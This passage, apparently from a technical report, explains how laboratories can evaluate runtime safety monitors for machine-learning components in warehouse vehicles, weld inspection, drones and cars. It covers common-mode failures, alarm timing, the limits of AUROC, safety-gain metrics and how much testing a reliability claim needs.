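The paper does not explain the principles in detail, and "smart" is too vague to test. Scores on test pictures measure how many anomalies a monitor detects and how many false alarms it raises, but they provide little information about shared failures or new risks. To assess those, the laboratory has to examine the design and deliberately break parts of the system.

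How strict the inspection should be depends on what the monitor does. ISO/IEC distinguishes AI that can make automatic decisions in a safety-related system from AI that only supports the system, for example with diagnostic information. It has a separate level for AI that can't affect the safety function because engineers have isolated it. A learned monitor that stops a vehicle by itself would probably belong in the strictest group. A practitioner interviewed by Heyn and colleagues objected to moving all responsibility for safety from the model to the monitor, and argued that the two should provide safety together. If a design relies on the monitor alone, any fault in the monitor leaves people unprotected.

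### Failures that the monitor shares with the component

A common-mode failure makes the component and the monitor fail together. Suppose the camera on the weld line freezes and keeps sending the same picture of a good weld. The component then passes every weld, and the monitor raises no alarm because the picture meets its brightness and blur rules. Ordinary test pictures would never reveal this failure, but a laboratory could find it in a minute by sending the same picture repeatedly.

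The ISO/IEC report lists ways to make such failures less likely. Different teams can build the component and the monitor, with different training data, labelling rules, sensors and computers. If the monitor also uses AI, the developer has to consider how independent the two are. The laboratory can go through the same list and ask what would happen if each item failed.

Two detection methods can differ in design and still share a weakness, so the laboratory has to look for shared weaknesses in the hazard analysis and then test for them. Kurzidem and colleagues, for example, added a motion detector that uses no AI because their original detector struggled with unusual poses. The motion detector should notice a worker who bends down, but both detectors may miss a worker who then stays still while tying a shoe. The system's three cameras help when a box hides someone from one of them, but not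 when all three are in the dark.

### Interference and late alarms

If the monitor runs on the same computer as the component, a fault in the component's software can stop the monitor from working. The component might use up the memory or processor time the monitor needs, or overwrite the monitor's data. Engineers call protection against this "freedom from interference". One practitioner told Heyn and colleagues that it requires safe communication and memory protection when critical and less critical software share a system. A laboratory can inspect these protections, then overload or crash the component and observe whether the monitor still raises an alarm.

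The monitor can also slow the component down. Another practitioner said that a monitor in a car has to use very little memory and computing power, and might need a separate device. A separate device would also reduce interference, but it adds cost and another connection that can fail.

Even without interference, the alarm may come too late. The time limit in the warehouse follows from the speeds in its ODD:

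1. The vehicle drives at 2 metres a second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared. It needs 1 second and 1 metre to stop.
2. A person walking towards it covers another 1.6 metres in that second, so braking must begin when they are at least 2.6 metres apart.
3. Suppose the person steps out from behind a rack 3 metres ahead. This leaves 0.4 metres.
4. The two approach each other at 3.6 metres a second and cover 0.4 metres in about 0.11 seconds.

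The camera, component, monitor and controller together have to finish within that time. A monitor that compares three successive pictures needs at least 0.2 seconds between the first and the third. Its alarm would be correct but too late to stop the vehicle before it reached the person. A count of justified alarms would still include it as a success.

Sharifi and colleagues build the time limit into the monitor. In one of their simulations, a taxiing aircraft must stay within 5 metres of the runway's centre line. If e is its distance from the line, the aircraft breaks the rule when |e| − 5 reaches zero. Their monitor forecasts this value far enough ahead to leave the system time to react. A laboratory could use the same idea to score any monitor, counting an alarm as justified only if the machine still had time to avoid harm.

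### Hardware faults and what happens after an alarm

Test scores apply only when the hardware works. In the warehouse, the cable between the monitor and the controller might break. If the controller treats silence as "no alarm", the vehicle will drive on without protection and nobody will notice. In a safer design, the monitor sends a regular "all clear" signal and the controller stops the vehicle when the signal is missing. The laboratory can unplug the cable and check whether the vehicle stops.

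Faults inside the computer are harder to imitate. ISO/IEC suggests changing individual weights in the network to see which changes lead to dangerous outputs. It cites research showing that deep networks are not very vulnerable to brief memory errors. But one wrong value in the alarm threshold could disable the monitor completely, so the laboratory should include the threshold and the rest of the monitor's software in these tests.

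ISO/IEC also lists the response to an alarm among the points developers should consider. The machine needs a safe state that it can still reach given its speed and weight. A vehicle carrying a tall load might tip the pallet onto someone if it brakes hard. On the weld line, the alarm sends the picture to an operator, so the laboratory should ask what happens when the operator is absent or has a long queue.

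Clearing an alarm too early can be as dangerous as never raising it. Suppose the warehouse monitor raises an alarm because the box around a worker suddenly vanished from the component's output, and the vehicle stops. A second later, none of the recent pictures has the box, so the monitor no longer detects a sudden change and clears the alarm. If the controller then restarts automatically, the vehicle will drive towards the worker, who is still crouching in the aisle. A test that ends when the alarm is raised would count the alarm as justified and miss the restart. The laboratory therefore has to continue the test until the worker has left the danger area or someone has confirmed that the area is clear.

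### Reporting the results

The report should let a reader judge the claim without having attended the tests. It should therefore contain:

- the versions, hardware and access that the laboratory had;
- the origin of the pictures, the labelling rules and the share of pictures that needed an alarm;
- the number of misses and false alarms for each condition and hazard;
- the alarm delays, including the longest;
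- the faults in the design and the parts that nobody inspected.

A single verdict is less useful if the monitor meets only part of the claim. For example, the warehouse monitor might meet every limit for people who walk but miss too many who crouch. The laboratory could report that the evidence supports the claim only for people who walk. The operator could then decide whether a barrier or a lower speed would deal with the remaining danger, or whether the developer has to improve the monitor first.

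In the road-vehicle procedure described by Marliere and colleagues, two people need one or two days to prepare an audit and three or four to carry it out, and the report may take up to 21 days. If there are faults to correct, a follow-up can last three months or longer. A manufacturer whose final score is below 80 has to start again. However, a system with one serious weakness could still reach 80 unless the procedure also sets minimum requirements for each hazard.

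A developer whose monitor fails will want to see the pictures it got wrong, but the laboratory needs pictures the developer has not seen for a second test. The laboratory could divide the test set in two from the start, show the developer only the errors from one part, and keep the other part secret for testing the next version.

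## How is a monitor's performance measured?

Factory managers who buy a monitor want to know how much danger it removes and how much production it interrupts. Most published scores instead measure how well the monitor recognises unusual pictures, often averaged over alarm thresholds that the factory would never use.

### Unusual pictures and wrong outputs

A monitor that recognises unusual pictures well may still be poor at catching errors, because the component can be right about an unusual picture and wrong about an ordinary one.

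Guérin and colleagues, whose simulated perfect OOD monitor still missed errors, also tested whether monitors rank the same on OOD detection as on error detection. They ran six monitors in 54 scenarios and scored them on recognising unusual pictures and on catching the network's errors. The two rankings differed. For example, the outside-the-box monitor clearly had the highest recall for errors, but not for unusual pictures. A buyer who picks the winner of an OOD benchmark may therefore not get the monitor that catches the most errors.

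"Unusual" is also hard to define. Guérin and colleagues cite work showing that even ordinary test pictures almost always lie outside the range that the training pictures span, so only the training pictures are certain not to be unusual. It is much easier to tell whether the component's output is wrong, provided the labels are reliable.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) points out that many OOD monitors test whether a picture produces atypical values inside the network or an unconfident output, rather than testing directly whether the picture is unusual. If a weld model has learned to use only the edges of the seam, a picture of some other part with similar edges could produce normal internal values, and the monitor would accept it.

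Unusual pictures still belong in the test set, as Guérin and colleagues recommend, since components often fail on them.

### What AUROC leaves out

Most learned monitors raise an alarm when a picture's score is above a threshold. The receiver operating characteristic is a curve that plots recall against the share of acceptable pictures that set off a false alarm, across all possible thresholds. The area under this curve is called the AUROC. Epic reported the same measure, as AUC, for its sepsis model, with patients who had sepsis in place of pictures that need an alarm.

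A plant has to run at one threshold, and *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025), a study of arc welding, calls the choice of threshold critical in real use. Two invented monitors show why:

- **Monitor A** gives 80% of wrong outputs a higher score than any right output. It gives the other 20% a lower score than any right output.
- **Monitor B** gives every wrong output a higher score than 80% of right outputs, but a lower score than the other 20%.

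Monitors A and B both have an AUROC of 0.80. If false alarms are acceptable on at most 5% of correct outputs, monitor A catches 80% of the errors and monitor B catches none. If at least 95% of errors must be caught, monitor A also raises an alarm on every correct output, while monitor B does so on only 20% of them.

The warehouse claim described earlier allows one false alarm in 18,000 pictures. Only the far left end of the curve meets that limit, and it contributes almost nothing to the area under the curve.

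Researchers often add a figure for a fixed threshold, such as "FPR95", but they define it in two ways. Some count acceptable pictures as the positive class, so FPR95 is the share of bad pictures missed when the monitor accepts 95% of good ones. Others count bad pictures as positive, so FPR95 is the share of good pictures rejected when the monitor catches 95% of bad ones. Monitor A scores 20% and monitor B 100% by the first definition, and the reverse by the second.

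Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, describe this confusion and test two real detectors at a single threshold. One is ODIN, which also took part in the traffic-sign benchmark. The other, SNGP, uses a network designed to keep track of how far a picture is from its training data. Both networks had learned to recognise ten kinds of everyday object, and the detectors had to pick out pictures from other collections. With the threshold set so that 5% of familiar pictures caused a false alarm, the results were:

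| Unfamiliar pictures | ODIN: AUROC | ODIN: missed | SNGP: AUROC | SNGP: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet (objects) | 99.1% | 4.3% | 97.4% | 14.1% |
| LSUN (scenes) | 97.9% | 11.4% | 99.1% | 5.0% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 89.9% | 50.9% | 99.1% | 5.0% |

ODIN missed half of the house numbers despite an AUROC of 89.9%. When the threshold was instead chosen with the help of a separate collection of unfamiliar pictures, ODIN missed only 17% of the house numbers but raised false alarms on almost 20% of familiar pictures.

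Many benchmarks avoid this difficulty with a new threshold for each collection. A plant can't do that, because it doesn't know which kind of bad picture will come next. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues therefore recommend fixing one threshold for the whole test in advance, using familiar pictures or a separate set of unfamiliar ones. LNE's precision and recall for the weld monitor are more useful to a plant than an AUROC would be, because they describe the monitor at the limits it used.

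A monitor with a perfect AUROC may still raise many false alarms if its scores shift slightly. Suppose every good weld picture scores 0.50 or less and every bad one 0.51 or more. The AUROC is 1, but if an ageing lamp raises all scores by 0.02, many good pictures may cross the threshold. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues propose the area under the threshold curve (AUTC), which penalises such narrow gaps. It averages the false-alarm rate and the miss rate over all thresholds between 0 and 1, so lower is better. However, a developer could improve the AUTC by stretching the scores and moving the threshold to match, without changing any alarms. A plant may learn more from the number of misses and false alarms at thresholds slightly above and below the chosen one.

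### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Recall and false-alarm rates weight all errors equally. Guerin and colleagues instead measure the consequences of errors. For each input, they add up how safe the machine is from that moment until the end of the run and, separately, how much useful work it does. They compare three systems: the component alone, the component with its monitor, and a component that never makes a mistake.

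Let S be the total safety after an input and W the total useful work. The subscript 0 stands for the component alone, m for the component with its monitor, and an asterisk for the perfect component. Averaged over all inputs in the ODD, with likely inputs counting for more, the measures are:

- **Safety gain** = average of (S_m − S_0), the danger the monitor removes.
- **Residual hazard** = average of (S* − S_m), the danger that remains.
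- **Availability cost** = average of (W_0 − W_m), the useful work lost because of the monitor.

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the average of (S* − S_0), which is the hazard of the component without a monitor. A safety gain of 0.05 is therefore excellent if the component's hazard was 0.06 and poor if it was 0.50. The safety gain can be negative if the response to an alarm is more dangerous than the error.

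Nobody can calculate these averages exactly, because that would require knowing the right answer for every possible input and every consequence of each output. Testers instead use a set of labelled pictures and estimate the consequences. In the simplest version, they count every miss as one unit of hazard and every false alarm as one unit of lost work.

Suppose the warehouse vehicle takes 1,000 pictures in 100 seconds, and the component's output is wrong on 100 of them. The monitor raises an alarm on 70 of the wrong outputs and on 45 of the 900 right ones.

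1. The safety gain is 70 ÷ 1,000 = 0.070.
2. The residual hazard is 30 ÷ 1,000 = 0.030.
3. The availability cost is 45 ÷ 1,000 = 0.045.

The recall is the safety gain divided by the component's original hazard, 0.070 ÷ 0.100 = 70%. The safety gain plus the availability cost is the share of all pictures that set off an alarm, 11.5%. A monitor that raised alarms at random on 11.5% of pictures would catch about 11.5% of the errors, so this monitor does much better than chance.

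It is also useful to compare published results with random alarms. In one of Guerin and colleagues' experiments, a monitor that read an image classifier's internal values had a safety gain of 0.074, a residual hazard of 0.251 and an availability cost of 0.154. It rejected 23% of the images and caught 23% of the errors, the same share that random alarms would catch on average at that rejection rate.

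The results change when the evaluation accounts for the consequences of each error. Suppose only 20 of the 100 wrong outputs in the warehouse concern a worker in the vehicle's path, and the others concern workers behind a fence. If the monitor caught 5 of the dangerous errors and 65 of the harmless ones, its recall is 70%, but it removed only a quarter of the danger. The safety gain is 0.005 and the residual hazard is 0.015.

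Lost work can differ just as much. If the 115 alarms came in 12 bursts and each burst stopped the vehicle for five seconds, the vehicle stood still for 60 of the 100 seconds, and the availability cost is 0.60 instead of 0.045. The 0.60 includes stops after justified alarms, which the simple count does not count as lost work.

### How safety assumptions change the result

Guerin and colleagues scored two systems in two ways each. One is the simulated car from the first section, which must brake for a pedestrian. The other is a drone that has lost track of its position over a city and must find a safe place to land. The last column below gives the safety gain as a share of the hazard without a monitor:

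| System | What the score counts | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Hazard removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Detector errors | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 | 76% |
| Car | Collisions and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 | 50% |
| Drone | Unsafe landing zones rejected | 0.805 | 0.195 | not relevant | 81% |
| Drone | Safety of the zone finally chosen | 0.108 | 0.212 | not relevant | 34% |

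The car's availability cost of 0.800 depends on both the monitor and the assumption that each run ends at the first emergency stop. It would be lower if the car could check its surroundings and drive on.

The drone's two safety gains, 0.805 and 0.108, are on different scales. The first pair of drone figures adds up to 1, which suggests that it covers only the unsafe zones, whereas the second pair covers all pictures. The fall from 81% to 34% is a fairer comparison, and still a large one. It happens because rejecting a safe landing zone can leave the drone with only dangerous ones, and the first way of scoring ignores such false alarms.

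### When higher recall makes a drone less safe

Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet studied this effect in more detail in *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing* (2022). A drone that needs to make an emergency landing photographs the city from about 50 metres. A neural network labels every part of the picture as road, building, tree and so on, and the software ranks the places where the drone could land. The monitor checks these places in order, starting with the best, until it accepts one. If it rejects them all, the drone switches off its motors and opens a parachute where it is, perhaps above a busy road.

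The simplest monitor examined each landing place again at full resolution. A more cautious one added two checks for uncertainty, one of which ran the network ten times with random parts switched off. These are the results for pictures with shifted pixels, which imitate a camera fault:

| | Full-resolution check alone | All three checks |
|---|---|---|
| Recall (unsafe places rejected) | 0.695 | 0.821 |
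| Safe places rejected | 0.141 | 0.267 |
| F1 score | 0.729 | 0.739 |
| Safety gain from the monitor | 0.134 | 0.053 |
| Extra time per picture | 2.3 seconds | 42 seconds |

The cautious monitor had higher recall and a higher F1 score, but it added less than half as much safety as the other monitor. It rejected nearly twice as many safe landing places, so the drone more often had to land somewhere worse or use the parachute. The resulting delay could also be dangerous, but the safety gain doesn't account for that.

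The contrast was even clearer with motion blur. The full-resolution check rejected 94% of unsafe places but also half of the safe ones, and its safety gain was only 0.026. On pictures with altered brightness, however, adding one of the uncertainty checks improved both recall and safety gain.

Each condition had only 70 pictures, so the gap between 0.134 and 0.053 could come from as few as six landings. The result also depends on the hazard scores. The researchers scored landing among trees as riskier than landing near people, because a tree may hide what is below it and the parachute slows the drone's fall. A city authority might disagree, and different scores could change how the monitors rank.

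To measure such effects, a tester needs to run the same situation with and without the monitor. Ferreira and colleagues describe simulations that do this, and cite research in which simulation revealed safety violations that tests on stored pictures had missed. A tester could stage hundreds of near-collisions in a simulated warehouse without putting anyone at risk. But simulations differ from real buildings, so some runs should take place in a test hall with a dummy.

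### The runway experiment

Dario and colleagues used the simple picture-counting measures for their runway detector. The 2,212 synthetic test pictures showed 79 runways, none of which had appeared in training. The last column below divides the availability cost by the safety gain:

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Correct answers lost per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
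| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | – |
| ODD | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 3.5 |
| OOD | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 3.7 |
| OMS | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 1.7 |
| ODD and OMS | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 2.7 |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 3.2 |

The network gave about four correct answers for every wrong one, so random alarms would discard about four correct answers for each error caught. The ODD and OOD monitors did little better than that, and only the OMS monitor was clearly better than chance.

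Adding the OOD monitor to the other two caught about 51 more errors but also rejected about 239 more correct answers, or 4.7 for each error caught. Rejecting the same number of the remaining pictures at random would have given the same ratio, so the OOD monitor did no better than chance on these pictures.

The ODD monitor should be judged less harshly because it rejects pictures taken outside the range of positions and angles in which the component is supposed to work, and an assessor might not count those as lost operation. Leaving them out would reduce the availability cost of the combination from 0.311 to 0.152. But the assessor would also have to leave out the errors on those pictures, which would reduce the safety gain from 0.097 to 0.051.

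### Reading the results for corrupted pictures

An OOD monitor should be most useful when something has gone wrong with the pictures. Dario and colleagues therefore made corrupted copies of the test set, with five kinds of corruption at three strengths. These are some of the OOD monitor's results, with the last two columns calculated from the others:

| Corruption | Hazard without monitor | Safety gain | Availability cost | Pictures rejected | Errors caught |
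|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog, mild | 0.242 | 0.089 | 0.311 | 40% | 37% |
| Fog, medium | 0.261 | 0.199 | 0.587 | 79% | 76% |
| Frosted blur, medium | 0.386 | 0.060 | 0.134 | 19% | 16% |
| Gaussian noise, mild | 0.319 | 0.319 | 0.679 | almost 100% | 100% |
| Gaussian noise, strong | 0.816 | 0.816 | 0.184 | 100% | 100% |

Gaussian noise is the random grain that a failing camera can produce. Under the strongest noise, the safety gain (0.816) and the availability cost (0.184) add up to 1, which means the monitor rejected every picture. The residual hazard is therefore zero, as it would be if the camera were switched off.

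The availability cost can also be misleading. The monitor rejected almost everything under both mild and strong noise, yet the availability cost is much lower for strong noise because the network gave fewer correct answers for the monitor to reject.

In all five rows, the share of errors caught is close to the share of pictures rejected. The monitor can detect that a picture is corrupted, at least when there is enough noise, but it can't distinguish the corrupted pictures the network will get wrong from those it will get right. Dario and colleagues consider the high rejection rate acceptable because such corruption is rare in practice. That is reasonable for strong noise, when the network is wrong four times out of five. It is less reasonable for medium fog, which can last for days at an airport and in which the network still gets 74% of the pictures right.

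The OMS monitor failed in the opposite way. Under the strongest noise, it caught only 6% of the errors. It examines the boxes the network draws, so it probably had little to examine when noise prevented the network from finding a runway.

Dario and colleagues implemented all three monitors themselves, adapting methods from earlier research. They conclude that the monitors reject too many correct answers for use in safety-critical systems, so there is no sign that they favoured their own work. But they chose simple versions to illustrate each type, and their results cover only one setting of each. Other implementations might do much better. They have published their code, so an outside laboratory could repeat the test and try other thresholds.

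### Who decides how much lost operation is acceptable?

Almost any monitor can remove more hazard if it is allowed to stop the machine more often. Suppose a laboratory tests the warehouse monitor at three thresholds:

| Threshold | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|
| High | 0.030 | 0.045 |
| Medium | 0.015 | 0.120 |
| Low | 0.005 | 0.400 |

Lowering the threshold from high to medium loses five correct answers for each additional error caught, and lowering it from medium to low loses 28. Whether catching more errors is worth this loss depends on how much the errors could harm people, which the laboratory cannot determine from the pictures.

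In Guerin and colleagues' method, the safety scores come from the safety analysis of the whole machine. This suggests that whoever is responsible for the machine's safety should first set the highest acceptable hazard, after consulting the people who work near the machine. The plant then chooses the threshold that meets this limit with the least lost production. If the limit is 0.015, that is the medium threshold. If the plant can't accept losing 12% of its operation, it needs a better monitor or a different safety measure, such as a fence or a lower speed, and should not raise the limit to suit the monitor.

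The developer should not choose the threshold alone, because a monitor that interrupts operation less often is easier to sell. The laboratory should not choose it either, but it can report results for a range of thresholds so that others can choose. A weighted total like the one in the 2025 weld challenge settles the choice in advance, because its weights set how much lost operation offsets a missed error.

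### When people switch the monitor off

False alarms cost money, and they can also reduce safety if people respond by switching the monitor off.

Suppose monitor A removes 70% of the hazard while it is running, but stops the vehicle so often that workers switch it off for 40% of the shift. If the hazard is spread evenly over the shift, monitor A removes 0.70 × 0.60 = 42% of it. Monitor B removes 50%, but rarely raises a false alarm, so nobody switches it off. Monitor B therefore protects the workers better, although it would score lower in a laboratory test. Monitor A would have to run for at least about 71% of the shift (0.50 ÷ 0.70) to do as well.

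The danger may not be spread evenly over time, because workers are most likely to switch the monitor off when they are in a hurry, which may also be when they step in front of vehicles.

Ignoring alarms has a similar effect wherever a person has to respond to them. If an operator on the weld line dismisses a justified alarm out of habit, the defective weld goes through, but the alarm would still be counted as a success in a tally of justified alarms.

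A plant can lock the monitor so that workers can't disable it. But if the machine then becomes too slow to use, they may get around the monitor in another way, such as by covering a sensor or driving the vehicle by hand. It is safer to observe how people behave during a trial period, recording how long the monitor is off, how often someone restarts the machine within a second or two of an alarm, and how many justified alarms nobody acted on. An evaluator can then use these figures to recalculate the safety gain for the monitor as people actually use it.

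## How much testing does a verdict need, and how long does it hold?

To show that a monitor misses fewer than 1% of a component's errors, a laboratory needs about 300 independent errors, and the monitor has to catch all of them. Testing alone cannot establish the much lower failure rates that safety standards require. A test result applies only to the version of the component that the laboratory tested. In one simulation, further training made a driving model safer on its own but more dangerous when combined with its monitor.

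### What a test without misses can show

Suppose a monitor misses each error with the same unknown probability p, and the outcome for one error doesn't affect the next. It then catches all n errors in a test with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a perfect score would occur only 5% of the time:

1. Set (1 − p)^n = 0.05.
2. Take logarithms, which gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.
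3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

If the monitor catches every error in the test, the exact formula gives 299 errors for a 1% bound on its miss rate at 95% confidence, and 2,995 for a 0.1% bound. For the 1% bound, one miss raises the number to 473 and two raise it to 628. The laboratory should set the number before it starts, because a tester who keeps adding cases until the result looks good will pass a bad monitor more than 5% of the time.

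Only cases that need an alarm count towards n. If the component is wrong on one picture in 1,000, the laboratory needs about 299,000 pictures to collect 299 errors. Collecting enough errors is even harder on the weld line, where defective welds are rare. If the model wrongly passed 15 defective welds in a test and the monitor raised an alarm on all 15, the monitor's true miss rate could still be as high as 18%.

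### Three hundred pictures of one worker

If the component processes ten pictures a second and misses a crouching worker in the warehouse for 30 seconds, it produces 300 wrong outputs. A monitor that catches the first will probably catch the rest, since the posture, clothing and light hardly change. The laboratory has in effect tested one case, and with n = 1 the upper bound on the monitor's miss probability is 95%.

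Pictures from the same incident are usually related but not identical. A correction from survey statistics gives a rough idea of the effect. If each incident contributes m pictures whose outcomes have correlation r, n pictures are worth about n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)r) independent ones. With 30 incidents of ten pictures each and a correlation of 0.5, the 300 pictures are worth about 55, and the bound rises from 1% to about 5%. A laboratory rarely knows r in advance, so counting incidents is safer. Thirty incidents without a miss give a bound of about 10%.

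According to Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, a random test is statistically valid only if it selects cases with the same probabilities as real operation and the tester can reliably tell right outcomes from wrong ones. The first condition is another reason to keep the results for extra pictures of rare hazards separate from those for the random sample.

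### Failure rates per hour

The IEC 61508 targets for a continuously operating safety function are given in dangerous failures per hour. By the same reasoning, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/t per hour after t hours without a failure.

| SIL | Dangerous failures must stay below | Failure-free hours needed | For one machine running day and night |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years |
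| 2 | 1 in 1 million hours | 3 million | 340 years |
| 3 | 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million hours | 300 million | 34,000 years |

A fleet of 100 vehicles could complete the testing required for SIL 1 in about four months. SIL 2 would take more than three years, during which nobody could change the software.

The standard is easier to satisfy by testing if a safety function has to act less than once a year. It then limits the probability of failure each time the function has to act, so 300 successful trials would support a claim of SIL 2, and 3,000 would support SIL 3. Littlewood and Rushby consider such tests feasible down to a failure probability of about 1 in 10,000. The warehouse monitor would not qualify, because a component that errs on one picture in 1,000 needs its monitor to act every 100 seconds.

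*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) is the classic analysis of these limits. For an assessor with no prior knowledge, the probability that software which has run for t₀ hours without failing will run for another t hours without failing is t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, there is therefore a 50% chance of another 1,000. The usual target for aircraft systems is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, and a 50% chance of running for a billion more hours without failure would require a billion hours of failure-free testing. An assessor who claims a million hours after testing for 1,000 must essentially have believed the claim before the test began.

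Evidence other than testing helps less than one might hope. Suppose a company's last eight monitors all met their targets. If the projects are alike and the assessor has no other information, the probability that the ninth monitor will meet its targets is (8 + 1) ÷ (8 + 2), or 90%. Littlewood and Strigini add that there is no accepted measure of how alike two software projects are.

Finding and fixing faults also brings diminishing returns. In data from a command and control system, total testing time rose almost twelvefold, from 6,380 to 74,364 units, while the mean time to failure rose less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054. Each fix may also introduce a new fault, so a developer who corrects a monitor after a failed test can't simply add the failure-free hours from before the correction to those that follow.

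According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one part of IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at SIL 4, while another part recognises that it is very difficult to demonstrate ultra-high reliability with such testing. For a factory monitor, testing can realistically support a claimed miss rate of about 1%. The rest of the safety argument has to come from the design and other protection, such as fences and low speeds.

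### When the component and the monitor fail together

An error gets past the monitor only if the component makes it and the monitor misses it:

rate of undetected errors = probability of a component error × probability of a miss, given an error

If the component errs on one picture in 1,000 and the monitor misses 1% of those errors, an error goes undetected on one picture in 100,000. A laboratory has to measure the monitor's miss rate on the component's actual errors, so it may not be able to demonstrate such a low rate by measuring the two rates separately in fairly small tests.

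Suppose the laboratory doesn't want to wait for real errors and creates its own by deleting the component's boxes from randomly chosen pictures of workers. The monitor misses 1% of these artificial errors. Real errors are not spread so evenly. Among a million pictures, the results might be:

| | Crouching workers | Other workers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |
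| Component errors | 600 | 396 | 996 |
| Errors the monitor misses | 300 | 2 | 302 |

The monitor misses half of the errors that involve crouching workers and about 0.5% of the others. Only 1% of the artificial errors involve crouching, so the laboratory measures a miss rate of 1%. But 60% of real errors involve crouching, so the monitor misses about 30% of all real errors. Undetected errors therefore occur on 3 pictures in 10,000, thirty times as often as the laboratory calculated.

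Littlewood and Strigini describe the same effect in versions of a program that separate teams write for the same task. If one version fails on an input, that input is probably difficult, so the other version is more likely to fail on it too. In experiments, a second version improved reliability, but by much less than it would have if the versions had failed independently.

Using real errors solves the problem but removes the saving. A component that errs on one picture in 1,000 needs about 299,000 pictures to make 299 errors. Showing directly that undetected errors are rarer than 1 in 100,000 takes about as many pictures. The shortcut saves work only if the laboratory substitutes other errors for the real ones, which is the step that can go wrong.

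Even at a rate of one undetected error in 100,000 pictures, a camera that takes ten pictures a second would have one about every three hours. Most of these errors would endanger nobody, but SIL 1 allows less than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours.

### A simple monitor that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a case in which assessors can multiply two probabilities. Their example is the British nuclear power station Sizewell B, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim it was free of faults. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler. It might contain no design faults, in which case it would never fail because of one, however long it operated.

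The argument replaces the second system's failure rate with the probability that it is imperfect:

1. Let P_A be the probability that the complex system fails when the reactor needs to shut down, and P_B the probability that the simple system contains any dangerous design fault.
2. If the simple system is perfect, the reactor shuts down even when the complex one fails.
3. If it is imperfect, assume the worst, which is that it fails every time the complex system does.
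4. The probability that both fail is then at most P_A × P_B.

Difficult inputs don't invalidate this multiplication, because a design fault is either present or absent whatever the input. The assessors' estimates can still be wrong for the same reason, for example if both teams misunderstood what the reactor needs. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term C for common causes. With C at 1 in 100,000, P_A at 1 in 1,000 and P_B at 1 in 100, the probability of failure is at most about 2 in 100,000. Half of that comes from C, so improving either system would not reduce the total below 1 in 100,000.

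They extend the argument to a monitor that watches a working system, adding a term for shared parts such as sensors. They consider it plausible that such a monitor has a 1 in 1,000 probability of being imperfect. This number is an expert's belief, not a measurement, and they acknowledged in 2012 that no one had experience assessing such probabilities. *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, also limits the simple product to cases where the second system is simple enough to be possibly perfect.

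A learned monitor doesn't meet that condition. A monitor with a measured recall of 95% is certainly imperfect, so P_B is 1 and the formula doesn't account for the errors it catches. Even a perfect test score would not help much, because there is no complete specification against which to prove the monitor correct. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, consider it unlikely that a possibly perfect machine-learning model exists for any real application, because failures are too easy to find.

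A fixed rule is a better candidate, but only if it describes the danger itself. Even if engineers proved that the weld monitor always applied its sharpness limit correctly, the monitor could miss every wrong verdict on a sharp picture. Littlewood and Rushby give the example of American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997. A monitor treated roll rates above 40 degrees a second as a sign of faulty data and triggered a reset, which blanked the pilots' instruments. The aircraft had stalled and really was rolling that fast. The monitor worked as specified, but the specified limit did not reliably distinguish faulty data from real rolling.

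In the warehouse, the argument would apply to the simple speed and braking-distance rules described earlier. A plant could rely on these rules for the basic protection of people and use the learned monitor to catch some of the remaining errors.

### How retraining can weaken a monitor

A monitor's miss rate can change without any change to the monitor, because the danger depends on which errors the machine-learning component makes. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, tested this with a simulated car driven by a neural network. A monitor without machine learning used laser measurements to brake before a collision. They saved the network at five stages of its training and tested each version in 2,400 scenarios, combining 150 starting points, four levels of traffic and four random variations.

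Each version first drove without the monitor. The researchers then replayed every run and allowed the monitor to brake only in the last two seconds before a crash. This let them check whether the monitor prevented that crash. It also meant the monitor could not cause accidents, as a real one might by braking in front of another car.

The second and fifth versions of the network were the safest on their own. The figures on the left of each arrow are for the second version, and those on the right for the fifth:

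| Traffic | Crashes per km without monitor | Share of crashes prevented | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice as many of both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

Extra training reduced the network's crashes in all four kinds of traffic when it drove without its monitor, but increased them in all four when the monitor was on. In the worst case, the fifth version had 26% fewer crashes than the second when both drove without the monitor, but 18% more when both drove with it.

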